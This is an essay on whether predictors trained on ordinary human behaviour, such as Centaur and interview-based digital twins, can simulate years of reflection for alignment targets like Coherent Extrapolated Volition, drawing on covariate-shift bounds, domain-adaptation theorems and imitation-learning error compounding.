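# Can models trained on ordinary human behaviour predict the results of long reflection?

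## What would a predictor of long reflection have to do?

Idealized preferences are what a person would want after reflecting under specified favourable conditions, such as having better information and far more time to think. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that a very capable AI should aim at people's idealized preferences, because what people ask for today may rest on ignorance or haste. Nobody has observed this kind of reflection, so the proposals depend on simulating it. Long reflection here means years or more of simulated thinking, learning and discussion by one person or a group, which requires a model of whoever does the thinking. The easiest model to build is a statistical predictor trained on ordinary behaviour such as survey answers, interviews and choices in short experiments. Developers test such predictors against minutes or hours of a person's behaviour, but the proposals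 would need one to stay accurate over years of simulated reflection.

### Two goals that refer to long reflection

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which begins with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a fair sense he wants box B, and to see this a helper has to imagine a Fred who differs from the real one only in knowing where the diamond is. In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. Yudkowsky reckons that Fred would need years before he could answer, even if he absorbed a crash education perfectly. His answer would probably depend on how his life went in the meantime, and it is unclear whether today's Fred would recognize any of the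 people he might become.

The essay's proposal for humanity is that an AI should start from what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. Each clause adds a requirement for the model. "Thought faster" also includes thinking better, even with more neurons. The clause about the people we wish we were applies to someone like Fred, who has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. To extrapolate Fred's wishes, the AI has to reduce the hatred in its model of him and see what he then thinks of his plan. The clause about maturing together requires the AI to simulate conversations as well as individuals.

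Yudkowsky's later encyclopedia entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the individual part to three directions of change: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. The entry also explains why forecasting people's future opinions would not be enough. If left alone for a thousand years, people might accidentally damage their own judgment while modifying their brains, and a correct forecast would include the opinions they formed as a result. The model therefore has to predict what a person would conclude under certain favourable conditions. Most of those conditions will never hold, so no later observation will show whether the prediction was right.

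Yudkowsky allowed that reflection may not always have one predictable result. He used "spread" for the degree to which an extrapolation is unpredictable, whatever the cause, and "muddle" for self-contradiction in what the person wants. When both grow too large, the AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. He also wanted uncertain and distant extrapolations to count for more as warnings than as instructions. These safeguards are sensible, but they work only if the model is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, since a model that is 95% sure of a conclusion the person would never reach does not trigger them.

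The essay allows the model of Fred to come from either a complete readout of his brain state or an approximate model of his mind. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) makes a more definite proposal. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines what is valuable, instead of a list of values. Christiano claimed that his formalization was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

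The construction starts with a detailed record of the inputs and outputs of a person in a box. A mathematical definition then replaces the person with the simplest model consistent with that record. In *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, this virtual person receives a large amount of computing power and the ability to copy himself, and eventually reports a value function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximize whatever value function he reports. He can take as long as he likes, because no computer has to run the whole simulation, and the AI only has to reason about how it would probably turn out.

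The definition needs the word "simplest" because any finite record fits endlessly many models, which can agree on every recorded exchange and still disagree about the next one. Choosing the simplest has some merit, because a slightly wrong model of a mind tends to make visibly wrong predictions quite soon, so a detailed record eliminates rivals quickly. But the record eliminates only models that get a recorded exchange wrong, and the virtual person will spend nearly all of his time in situations it doesn't cover. The definition requires only that the model match the person's inputs and outputs, so the model may not work like the person's brain internally.

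### Behavioural predictors and emulation-grade models

A behavioural predictor is a model fitted to what people say and do, which outputs a probability for each possible next response. Developers usually train it to lower its average log loss over millions of responses. The loss on each response is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the response the person actually made. The loss is about 0.22 when *p* is 80% and 2.30 when *p* is 10%. It doesn't depend on how the person arrived at the response.

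Today the starting point is usually a language model, which has already learned to predict text. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the open model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The training counted the loss only on the human responses and took about five days on a single graphics processor. On data from people left out of training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama.

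Centaur models people in general, but a predictor of one person's reflection must model that person. Developers usually attempt this by describing the person in a language model's prompt. Researchers call the result a digital twin, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines as a model made from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that individual would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys and economic games. In the current version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 reads a person's interview and survey answers, then answers new questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, it matched the person's own answer 72.8%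 of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers 79.5% of the time. Choosing the most common answer in the sample would have scored 59.3%.

That is a good result for a cheap method, but an uneven one. In the games, which participants played for real money, the interviews and surveys predicted choices no better than age, race and other basic facts. Basic facts also add little by themselves. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested language models on Psych-201, a collection of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Adding each participant's age, education, diagnosis and questionnaire scores to the prompt hardly improved the models' predictions of that participant's responses. They also found that the further training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes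 it worse at predicting people, and that the gap is wider in newer models. A developer who wants a stand-in for Fred should probably not start with a model trained heavily as an assistant.

All these scores measure how well models predict familiar kinds of responses that the researchers held back. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), a survey research paper, similarly argues that existing benchmarks mainly measure how well twins predict held-out answers, which does not show how much future measurement of real people a twin could replace.

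An emulation-grade model, by contrast, reproduces the internal causal process behind a person's behaviour in enough detail that someone can run it forward and alter it from inside. A table of past tides may predict next month's high water very well, but an engineer who wants to know the tides after a sea wall is removed needs a physical model of the harbour. Turning down Fred's hatred of Steve is like removing the sea wall, because it changes the process that produces the behaviour. The usual proposal for building such a model of a person is to scan the brain and simulate it, at a level of detail anywhere from simplified neurons to molecules.

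A behavioural predictor is attractive because it needs no brain scan, only records that people already produce or can produce in an afternoon, and it costs little to train and run. It may also avoid what Bostrom named mind crime. As Yudkowsky describes it, a model detailed enough to predict a person well might itself be a person who can suffer and who dies when the program stops. Even an inexact model might be a person, and he thinks the problem is especially likely to arise when a system is asked to predict what people would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought.

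### Where reflection departs from the data

The problem with training a model on ordinary human behaviour to predict the results of long reflection is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which people use it. A waiter who has learned what the weekday breakfast crowd orders faces the same problem when guessing orders on Saturday night.

Statisticians classify such shifts by what has changed. Write *X* for the situation and *Y* for the response. Their joint probability is *P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X)*, so a shift can come from a change in either factor. In covariate shift, *P(X)* changes while *P(Y | X)* stays the same, so the person meets different situations but responds to each as before. Suppose Anna always orders iced coffee on hot days and tea on cold ones. During a heatwave, she orders more iced coffee because there are more hot days.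 In concept shift, *P(Y | X)* itself changes. If Anna's doctor tells her to give up caffeine, she orders lemonade on hot days instead. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts how students will answer, calls this concept drift and describes it as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since *P(Y | X)* is what a predictor tries to estimate.

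Which label fits depends partly on what information about the situation the predictor receives. If the waiter hears about the doctor's advice, and has seen other customers get similar advice, then Anna's lemonade is an ordinary response to a new circumstance. A predictor that receives the whole record of someone's five years of thought could, in principle, treat those years as one more circumstance. This works only to the extent that the record contains whatever changed the person, and only if the training data show how people respond to similar records.

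Long reflection differs from ordinary behaviour because it lasts longer, new arguments come up, and the person reasoning changes.

The length of the reflection is the easiest requirement to quantify. Ten years of eight-hour days is 29,200 hours, or 58,400 half-hour conversations. Park and colleagues' interviews, the main source of information about each person, lasted about two hours, so the reflection would be about 14,600 times as long. If each simulated half-hour contains thirty remarks, ten years contain about 1.75 million. Psych-201 has about 125 responses per participant, and each record covers one experimental session. No collection of behavioural data comes near that horizon (the number of steps in a simulation) for a single person.

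New arguments are much of the reason to reflect at all. If Fred's ten years only took him through considerations that people have already written down, a good library might be as useful. We hope he would find better ones, and the predictor would then have to predict his reaction to an argument that has no recorded reactions. This can be treated as covariate shift if we assume that only the argument is new and Fred's way of weighing arguments is fixed, but people are probably less fixed than that.

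The hardest case is a reasoner who changes. Some change comes with learning and age. Both of Yudkowsky's versions also allow for self-modification, in which a person deliberately changes their own memory, abilities, motives or way of thinking. A person who has removed their own envy may answer an old question differently, and may have left no trace of the change in anything they said.

### Three ways to use a predictor

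How much each departure matters also depends on how a predictor of the next response is used to simulate years of reflection. The direct way is a rollout, a simulation in which the predictor's own outputs become part of the history it predicts from. The program draws a response from the predictor's probabilities, adds it to the history, adds whatever the simulated world supplies next (a colleague's objection, a page of a book), and repeats. The accuracy figures for digital twins and most of those for Centaur come from an easier test, prediction on human history, in which the context is always a real person's record and the model predicts only the next response. After a bad guess, the real record puts the model back on course, but nothing does this in a rollout. Binz and colleagues regard rollouts as a much stronger test, and Centaur did well on the three they tried, reproducing for example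 the mixture of learning strategies found among human players of a decision game. However, those were laboratory tasks that real participants finish in one sitting.

Another method is to describe Fred in a prompt, state that he has now spent ten years thinking under good conditions, and ask the model what he believes. This takes a single prediction, so errors can't build up over many steps. But the training data contains no real person's answer after ten such years, and log loss can correct a model only on answers that somebody gave. The model's answer may therefore be closer to the way people write about wise old men than to anything Fred would think.

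Another option is to assemble the result from many short consultations. Someone breaks the large question into pieces small enough for half an hour's thought, puts each piece to a fresh copy of the predictor, and combines the answers. In the scheme known as "humans consulting HCH", each simulated person can also pass subquestions on to further copies. Christiano's virtual person could already have worked this way, since he could copy himself. Each prediction then stays close to the kind of behaviour in the training data, and the real Fred could answer some of the pieces himself. The drawback is that no one ever thinks for longer than half an hour, so whatever a person would have kept in their head from the third year to the fourth has to fit into notes that a newcomer can absorb and use in that time.

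## What does accuracy on ordinary behaviour guarantee about behaviour never observed?

Developers test a predictor on recorded behaviour and then rely on it for behaviour nobody has recorded. Statisticians have worked out some conditions under which the predictor's accuracy carries over. The easiest case to analyse is covariate shift, where Fred's way of responding stays fixed.

### When reflection stays within the data

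Write *p(x)* for the probability that situation *x* comes up in the training data, and *q(x)* for the probability that it comes up in reflection. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, call a shift *B*-bounded if the ratio *q(x)/p(x)* never exceeds *B*. In other words, no situation is more than *B* times as likely in reflection as in training. The average error in reflection is then at most *B* times the average error in training, and the proof takes one line:

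Σ *q(x) e(x)* = Σ [*q(x)/p(x)*] *p(x) e(x)* ≤ *B* Σ *p(x) e(x)*

Here *e(x)* is the predictor's expected error in situation *x*, on any non-negative measure. It is the same on both sides because Fred responds to *x* the same way.

Suppose one in 1,000 training conversations is about whether Fred should alter his own memory, compared with one in ten conversations in reflection. Then *B* is 100. A predictor that is wrong about all of these conversations and right about everything else is 99.9% accurate in training, which would give a developer little reason to worry. But its error rate rises from 0.1% in training to 10% in reflection, so errors can grow by the full factor of *B*.

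The standard correction weights each training example by *q(x)/p(x)*, so that rare but important situations count for more. This requires knowing the ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) warns that corrections based on an estimated ratio can be fragile even when the shift looks minor. Nobody has a sample of the situations in a long reflection from which to estimate the ratio. What Fred reads and discusses in the third year depends on what he concluded in the second, so a developer would have to simulate the reflection to find out which situations it contains.

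The bound gets much weaker as reflection gets longer. Late in reflection, Fred's situation is his whole history so far. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the ratios multiply too. If each step can be 1.1 times as likely in reflection as in training, a history of 100 steps can be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. To guarantee an error rate of 10% after 100 steps, the developer would need a training error below about one in 138,000 on histories of that length. Over ten years of half-hour conversations, *B* would have more than 2,400 digits. The bound weakens this way even when the predictor always works from a real person's record, so the problem adds to the errors that build up in a rollout.

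The largest ratio can be too pessimistic. Suppose each remark Fred hears has a 50% chance of disagreeing with him in ordinary life and a 55% chance in reflection, independently of the other remarks. A disagreement is then 1.1 times as likely in reflection as in ordinary life, and an agreement 0.9 times as likely. Only a history of 100 disagreements in a row reaches the ratio of 13,800, and such a history will practically never occur. A typical history in reflection, with 55 disagreements and 45 agreements, is only about 1.65 times as likely there as in ordinary life.

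Ma and colleagues also analyse a weaker condition, which limits the average of the squared ratio across training situations instead of the largest ratio. In Fred's case, this average is 1.01 for one remark and 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, for a hundred. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error rate in reflection is then at most the square root of the product of 2.7 and the training error rate, so a 1% error rate in training guarantees at most about 16% in reflection. That guarantee is usable, but the average is also multiplied by 1.01 with each remark. After 1,000 remarks it is about 21,000, and the limit on the error rate in reflection is below 100% only if the training error rate is below one in 21,000.

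The calculation also assumes that every detail of the history matters. If Fred's next response depended only on the last few remarks, and the predictor used only those, the ratio would stay small however long he thought. But then nothing from his first year could affect what he says in the tenth, and there would be little point in letting him think for so long.

### Situations the data never contain

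If reflection leads to situations with no probability in training, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the expected response in such situations is "arbitrary", meaning that the training distribution is compatible with any response. The usual definition of concept shift also fails here, because it compares how Fred responds now with how he responded before, and the training distribution does not define an earlier way of responding to situations it never produces.

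Rare situations can be missing from training data even if no conversation has a probability of exactly zero. A situation that comes up once in a billion responses has about a 97% chance of being missing from a collection the size of Psych-201, which has almost 26 million responses. Training cannot directly correct what a predictor does in a situation that never appears in the data, so in practice a very small probability differs little from zero.

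Chen and Xia restore a bound by pairing each new situation with training situations that resemble it. Their bound adds two penalties to the training error, one for how far apart the paired situations are and one for how differently people respond to them. The model's output and the measure of error must both vary smoothly, so that a small change in the situation can't cause a sudden jump in either. This method is hard to apply to arguments, because two proofs may differ by a single symbol and a careful reader will accept one and reject the other. Either the distance between the proofs has to reflect what matters in a proof, or the second penalty will be large. Measuring the second penalty would also require real responses from people who had reflected for years.

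### Allowing for a person who responds differently

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that does not assume Fred responds in the same way in both settings. It covers yes-or-no predictions. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, it is:

error in reflection ≤ error in training + ½*d* + *λ*

The first term is how often the predictor is wrong about Fred's ordinary answers, which developers can measure.

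The second is a distance between ordinary life and reflection. It depends on the class of models that the developer is choosing from, such as all the possible settings of one neural network. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate about ordinary situations and at some rate about situations in reflection. The largest difference between these two rates, across all pairs of models, is ½*d*. Estimating it requires examples of both kinds of situation, but doesn't require knowing how Fred would answer.

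The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined error, in training plus reflection, that any single model in the class achieves. Suppose Fred reverses his answer to a question after five years of thought. If the models receive only the question, none of them can predict both answers, and *λ* is large. A model that also receives the record of those five years might predict both. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when *λ* is large, no model does well in both settings, so we can't expect to find a good model for reflection by training on ordinary behaviour alone.

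With a training error of 5%, a *d* of 0.6 and a *λ* of 0.1, the bound on error is 45%, barely below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A richer class of models doesn't clearly lower the bound. A language model with billions of adjustable weights can represent many versions of Fred, probably including one that is right about him before and after he reflects, and this lowers *λ*. But it can also represent pairs of Freds who agree in every ordinary conversation and disagree throughout reflection, which raises ½*d* towards its maximum of 1. Nobody can measure *λ* without Fred's answers from the end of the reflection, so a developer has to assume that it is small.

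A high bound leaves open the possibility that a predictor will fail, and a better training method can't rule this out without further assumptions or some answers from reflection. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a small distance and a small *λ* are both necessary for a guarantee, even if the person responds to each situation exactly as before. In one of its examples, the training situations are evenly spaced points on a line, where the right answer is always "no", and the new situations are the points halfway between them, where the right answer is always "yes". No point belongs to both sets, so the person never answers the same situation in two ways, and covariate shift holds. The distance for the simple models in the example can be made arbitrarily small, yet the model that fits the training data best is wrong about nearly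 all the new points.

Real people don't alternate like this, which is a good reason to expect behavioural predictors to do better than the worst case. But that people don't alternate is a belief about how they work, and any confidence in predictions about reflection depends on such beliefs as well as on test scores.

### Two models of Fred

The failure can also occur in less artificial cases. Suppose the training data consist of 200 half-hour conversations with Fred, each about a different opinion of his, and one of these opinions is that breaking a promise is always wrong. A developer has two models of Fred. In both, each half-hour spent thinking about an opinion adds one unit of doubt about it. The doubt doesn't affect what Fred says until it reaches 100 units, when he gives up the opinion.

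In both models, each half-hour adds one unit of doubt. In the first, he loses a tenth of his existing doubt before each new half-hour, so if *D* is his doubt after one half-hour, it becomes 0.9*D* + 1 after the next. In the second, he loses none, so *D* becomes *D* + 1.

In both models, Fred starts every recorded conversation with no doubt and ends it with one unit. The models therefore give the same probability to every word he says, and their log losses are identical. Suppose Fred then thinks about promises for eight hours a day for a month, or 480 half-hours. In the fading model, his doubt levels off just below 10 units, and he ends the month defending his principle as firmly as he began. In the lasting model, his doubt reaches 100 units after 50 hours, on the seventh day, and he abandons the principle.

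Ten times as many half-hour conversations about other opinions would not distinguish the two models. A two-hour interview about promises wouldn't either, since Fred would finish it with 3.4 units of doubt in one model and 4 in the other. Watching him think about promises for a week would distinguish them.

People do leave some evidence of longer thought in diaries, letters and books that took years to write. A language model trained on these may have learned how quickly the writers' doubts tend to fade. How much that helps it predict Fred depends on how closely he resembles those writers.

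### Do wrong models give themselves away?

*Human Minds are Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that modelling a person may be as hard as teaching an AI human values directly. Small physical changes can transform a person. A little LSD can convince someone that the world will end in four hours, and damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can change their moral judgments. So a slightly wrong description of a brain might describe someone with quite different values. Some commenters thought the evidence from brain damage was less clear-cut than the post suggested.

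Christiano replied in the comments that fragility makes a person easier to specify, since observation soon exposes a slightly wrong model. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a wrong model gives each of Fred's actual responses, on average, 0.9 times the probability that the true model gives it. After 100 responses, the odds in favour of the wrong model have fallen by a factor of about 38,000. A long record is very good at exposing mistakes because of the same multiplication that makes long reflection hard to cover.

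But this works only for mistakes that affect the model's predictions of recorded behaviour. Fred's two models give every recorded response the same probability, so the ratio between them is still 1 after a million responses. Of the changes in the post, the effect of LSD would probably show up in almost any conversation, so the data would soon rule out a model with that fault. A change in moral judgment might not show up in a record of coffee orders and memory tests, and a fault in how doubts accumulate over weeks could go unnoticed in nearly all the data that developers now collect.

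Christiano also thought the simulated person should settle on an indirect instruction, such as to do whatever people want and ask them when the time comes. Many slightly different Freds might agree on that even if they disagreed about promises, so the proposal would need less accuracy. The remaining danger is errors that change the instruction itself.

### Would the simplest model be the right one?

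When several models fit the record equally well, the obvious choice is the simplest, which is the one Christiano's formal definition of the virtual person selects. A common way to make this precise is to give each model a starting weight of 2 to the power −*L*, where *L* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A model that needs 20 more bits than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

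A proof by Ma and colleagues gives some support to a preference of this kind. It shows that, for a broad family of problems with a bounded ratio, a method that penalizes complicated functions comes close to the best possible accuracy in the new situations. Choosing the function in the class that best fits the training data can fall well short of that accuracy, even though it does as well when there is no shift. However, the proof requires a bounded ratio, and Fred's month of thought about promises has zero probability in a record of separate half-hours.

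In Fred's case, preferring simpler models makes the problem worse. The model with lasting doubts is slightly simpler than the one with fading doubts, because it needs no rule for fading. But a model with no doubts at all is simpler still and fits the 200 conversations just as well. If the real Fred's doubts last, this model predicts every half-hour conversation correctly but is wrong about the month. The same is likely to happen whenever a mental process leaves no trace in the record, because a model that omits the process is simpler.

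A preference for simplicity should help when the same processes produce both fast and slow behaviour. A short law of gravity that fits last month's tides also fits next year's, because the same forces are at work. If the way Fred remembers, hesitates and corrects himself within half an hour depends on the processes that later change his mind, the shortest description of a detailed enough record of his behaviour might have to include those processes. How much of a person's slow thinking shows in their fast behaviour is a question about psychology that a preference for simplicity doesn't settle.

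Even a very rich record of a person's behaviour might not lead to a model of the person's own mechanism. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) considers a universe whose laws have a short description. The shortest way to specify the behaviour of a person, Fred, might then be to describe the whole universe and point to where Fred is. Alternatively, the shortest description might specify a powerful outside agent who is simulating the experiment and could choose what "Fred" says next. These problems arise in an ideal search through all possible programs. Developers instead train neural networks, which are not the shortest programs that fit the data, so it is unclear how far the benefits or hazards of ideal simplicity apply to them.

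### Predicting behaviour and inferring preferences

Some proposals need more than a prediction of what Fred will do. To turn down his hatred, an AI has to know which of his reactions come from hatred and which express what he really wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) examined whether simplicity could help separate the two. It described a person by a reward function *R*, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The person's policy, meaning what they would do in every circumstance, is *p(R)*.

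Very different pairs of wants and planner give the same policy. Fred might want sensible things and pursue them imperfectly. He might want nothing, and have a planner that produces his behaviour regardless. Or he might want only to do whatever he does, and be perfectly rational about it. Anyone who has the policy can construct the last two pairs with a few extra lines of program, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the wants and the planner of the sensible Fred gives a Fred who wants the opposite things but whose planner pursues the opposite of what he wants. He behaves identically to the sensible Fred, and his description is hardly any longer.

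Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a different button. Flipping the switch might be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, it might release the agent from a tiresome social obligation, or it might change which button the agent enjoys pressing. We know the agent's complete program, and it is consistent with all three explanations.

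Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an AI needs assumptions about what counts as rational behaviour, which it can't get from observation alone. They argue only informally that the sensible pair is more complicated than the empty ones. One could reasonably argue that human behaviour is so intricate that real wants and biases are the shortest way to produce it. Even so, that wouldn't rule out the reversed Fred, whose description would still be about as short.

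Their theorem is about inferring preferences, not predicting behaviour. It assumes that the AI knows Fred's policy perfectly, including what he would say after ten years of thought. A behavioural predictor doesn't know this, so the theorem isn't evidence that simple models predict people badly. It also doesn't rule out a proposal like Christiano's, in which the virtual person reports his own conclusions, because his report is itself behaviour. It does apply to an AI that has to decide which of Fred's reactions to correct before asking him what he thinks.

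## How do small errors grow in a long simulation?

Suppose a predictor gets Fred's next remark right 999 times out of 1,000 in prediction on human history. In a rollout, a wrong guess stays in the history. A colleague replies to something the real Fred would not have said, and the predictor has to continue a conversation that never took place. It may be worse at this than at continuing real conversations, in which case it will soon make another mistake. Testing on human history measures how often errors start, but to find out how far they spread, researchers have to compare those results with rollouts, as they did with DEBATE, a benchmark of real group discussions.

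Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which engineers train a program to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the program learns to predict the expert's next action. Training a language model to predict the next word is a special case. Here the expert is Fred, who needs no particular skill.

### After the first mistake

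Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon. Let *H* be the number of steps and *e* the predictor's average error rate per step on Fred's own path, and let each wrong step cost 1. On human history, the expected cost is *eH*. In a rollout, the predictor stays on Fred's path until its first mistake. The chance that it ever makes one is at most the sum of its error rates over all the steps, which is also *eH*. After that mistake it is in unfamiliar territory and may be wrong at every remaining step, which costs at most *H*. Multiplying the chance of leaving the path by the greatest possible cost of leaving it gives:

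expected cost of a rollout ≤ *eH* × *H* = *eH*²

With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the predictor makes one mistake on human history. The bound for the rollout is 1,000 mistakes, so it allows every step to be wrong. This can happen if, on human history, the predictor always gets the first step wrong and the other 999 right. Its error rate is 0.001, but its rollout may never reach Fred's path. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the predictor never recovers, about 368 of the 1,000 steps will be wrong.

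*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example by the computer scientist Matti Kääriäinen, in which errors can cancel. Suppose Fred answers the same yes-or-no question at every step and always gives the same answer. The predictor repeats the previous answer but accidentally flips it one time in 1,000. When it sees Fred's real previous answer, it is 99.9% accurate. In a rollout, it sees its own previous answer instead, so after one flip it stays wrong until it flips again. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 wrong answers in 1,000 steps, and in a much longer run about half of the answers are wrong.

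A ten-year reflection contains 1.75 million remarks. The bound guarantees that at most a tenth of them are wrong only if the predictor makes no more than one mistake per 17.5 million remarks from human history.

Real people are partly unpredictable, so a wrong guess isn't always a fault in the model. The argument still works if *e* measures the gap between the model's probabilities and Fred's. If Fred would say yes 61% of the time and the model gives yes a probability of 60%, the gap is one percentage point, so *e* = 0.01. One can then pair simulated answers with real ones so that they differ only 1% of the time, and the derivation still holds.

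### What complete records would change

In some circumstances, error doesn't grow with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied training with log loss, the usual method for language models, and measured errors over whole records instead of single steps. A predictor that errs once in 1,000 steps will leave Fred's path in about 63% of 1,000-step records, so a few such records are enough for log loss to favour a model that stays on it. Longer records expose rarer mistakes, which makes up for the greater damage a mistake can do in a longer run.

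The proof also uses a symmetry. If Fred always does the same thing in the same situation, his path and the rollout are identical until the first mistake. The chance of ever leaving the path is therefore the same whether the predictor is following Fred's record or its own outputs. For a class of *N* models, *n* complete records and a risk *δ* that the guarantee fails, that chance is at most:

8 ln(*N*/*δ*) / *n*

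The number of complete records needed doesn't depend on the number of steps in each record, *H*. With a million models and a 5% risk, 1,400 records keep the chance of leaving Fred's path below 10%, whether each has 100 steps or 1.75 million. The expected loss then grows in proportion to *H* if each step can add a loss of 1, but doesn't grow with *H* if the total loss has a fixed limit.

Fred is harder to copy if he doesn't always respond in the same way. To keep the expected error below a fixed amount, the developer may then need a number of records that grows with *H*² rather than *H*. The number depends on how much his chance choices affect what comes later. It can still grow in proportion to *H* if a stray remark in the first year makes little difference to the rest, but it may grow with *H*² if the remark could affect which career he takes up.

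Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to copy expert networks. Longer runs did not significantly increase how far the copy fell short of the expert when the task was to make a stick figure walk or to play an Atari game, but they did when the task was to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Walking for twice as long requires no new skill, whereas longer sequences of brackets needed a more complicated expert. Reflection is probably more like the brackets, since Fred in his tenth year has to keep track of conclusions from the previous nine.

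The most important of the result's three premises is that the records are as long as the simulation. Long reflection doesn't meet it, because nobody has recorded even one person reflecting for ten years under the conditions the proposals describe. With half-hour records, we can rule out only the mistakes that show up within half an hour, which is why we couldn't tell the Fred whose doubts fade from the Fred whose doubts last.

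Another premise is that the class of models contains the expert exactly, but no neural network is likely to match a human being exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) proved that when the class is imperfect, training with any next-word objective can produce a model that is worse than the best one in the class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Other methods could in principle keep this factor constant.

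The remaining premise is that the model uses the same adjustable weights, or parameters, at every step, as language models do. Sharing parameters allows evidence from one step to improve predictions at another, but it can help predict Fred's tenth year only if what he does then has something in common with the years in the data.

### Getting back on track

Some mistakes can be corrected before they do lasting harm. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road steers back to the middle, and ten seconds later the drift has made no difference. Imitation learning researchers call such a problem recoverable. One measure of recoverability is *u*, the most that a single wrong move by the program can add to the total error if the expert takes over for the rest of the run. On a wide road *u* is small, but on a cliff edge it can be as large as the number of steps remaining.

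Even when an expert could recover from a mistake, a program trained only on good driving may not be able to, because it has never seen the expert steer back from the edge of the road. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to supply these missing examples. The developer trains a program on recordings of the expert, lets it drive, and records the situations it reaches. The expert then says what they would have done in each one. The developer adds these answers to the training data, trains a new program on all of it, and repeats the process. In their tests, a human player supplied the correct steering for a racing game, and DAgger did better than earlier methods.

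After DAgger, the extra cost of a run is at most *u* × *e* × *H*, where *e* is now the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and a *u* of 5, this bound is 5, compared with 1,000 before. If *u* is 1,000, the bound is 1,000 again and DAgger gives no improvement. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves more generally that consulting the expert during training can't improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. Foster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for models with shared parameters, but also constructed cases where consultation helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but easy to correct for afterwards, so the program does better by learning the correction.

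DAgger could improve simulations of Fred over an hour or a week. A developer would show Fred a transcript of what the predictor had him say, stop at various points, and ask what he would really have said next. But in the third year of a simulation, the question is what Fred would say after three years of thought and the conclusions he had reached. The real Fred has spent an afternoon reading about those conclusions. He can say how he reacts to them now, and DAgger would train the predictor to give the simulated Fred that reaction in year three.

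Whether the real Fred could recover from a mistake in the simulation depends on the mistake. If the simulation makes him add up a column of figures wrongly, he will probably notice when the total makes no sense. If it makes him insult a close friend who then stops talking to him, the real Fred might be unable to repair the damage even if he took over immediately.

### Do errors shrink or grow?

A simple model helps to see what is at stake. At each step, the simulation multiplies its existing error by *r* and adds a new error of 0.01:

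next error = *r* × current error + 0.01

Errors shrink between steps if *r* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Starting with no error, the totals are:

| *r* | Error after 100 steps | Error after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1.01 | 1.70 | 20,958 |

At *r* = 0.9, the error settles at 0.1, where it loses as much at each step as it gains. At *r* = 1.01, the calculated error exceeds 20,000. Opinions are on a scale from 0 to 1, so in practice the error stops growing after about 70 steps, when the simulated opinion has nothing to do with the real one. At *r* = 0.99, the error also ends up as large as the whole scale, so a slight tendency to self-correct isn't enough to keep the simulation accurate.

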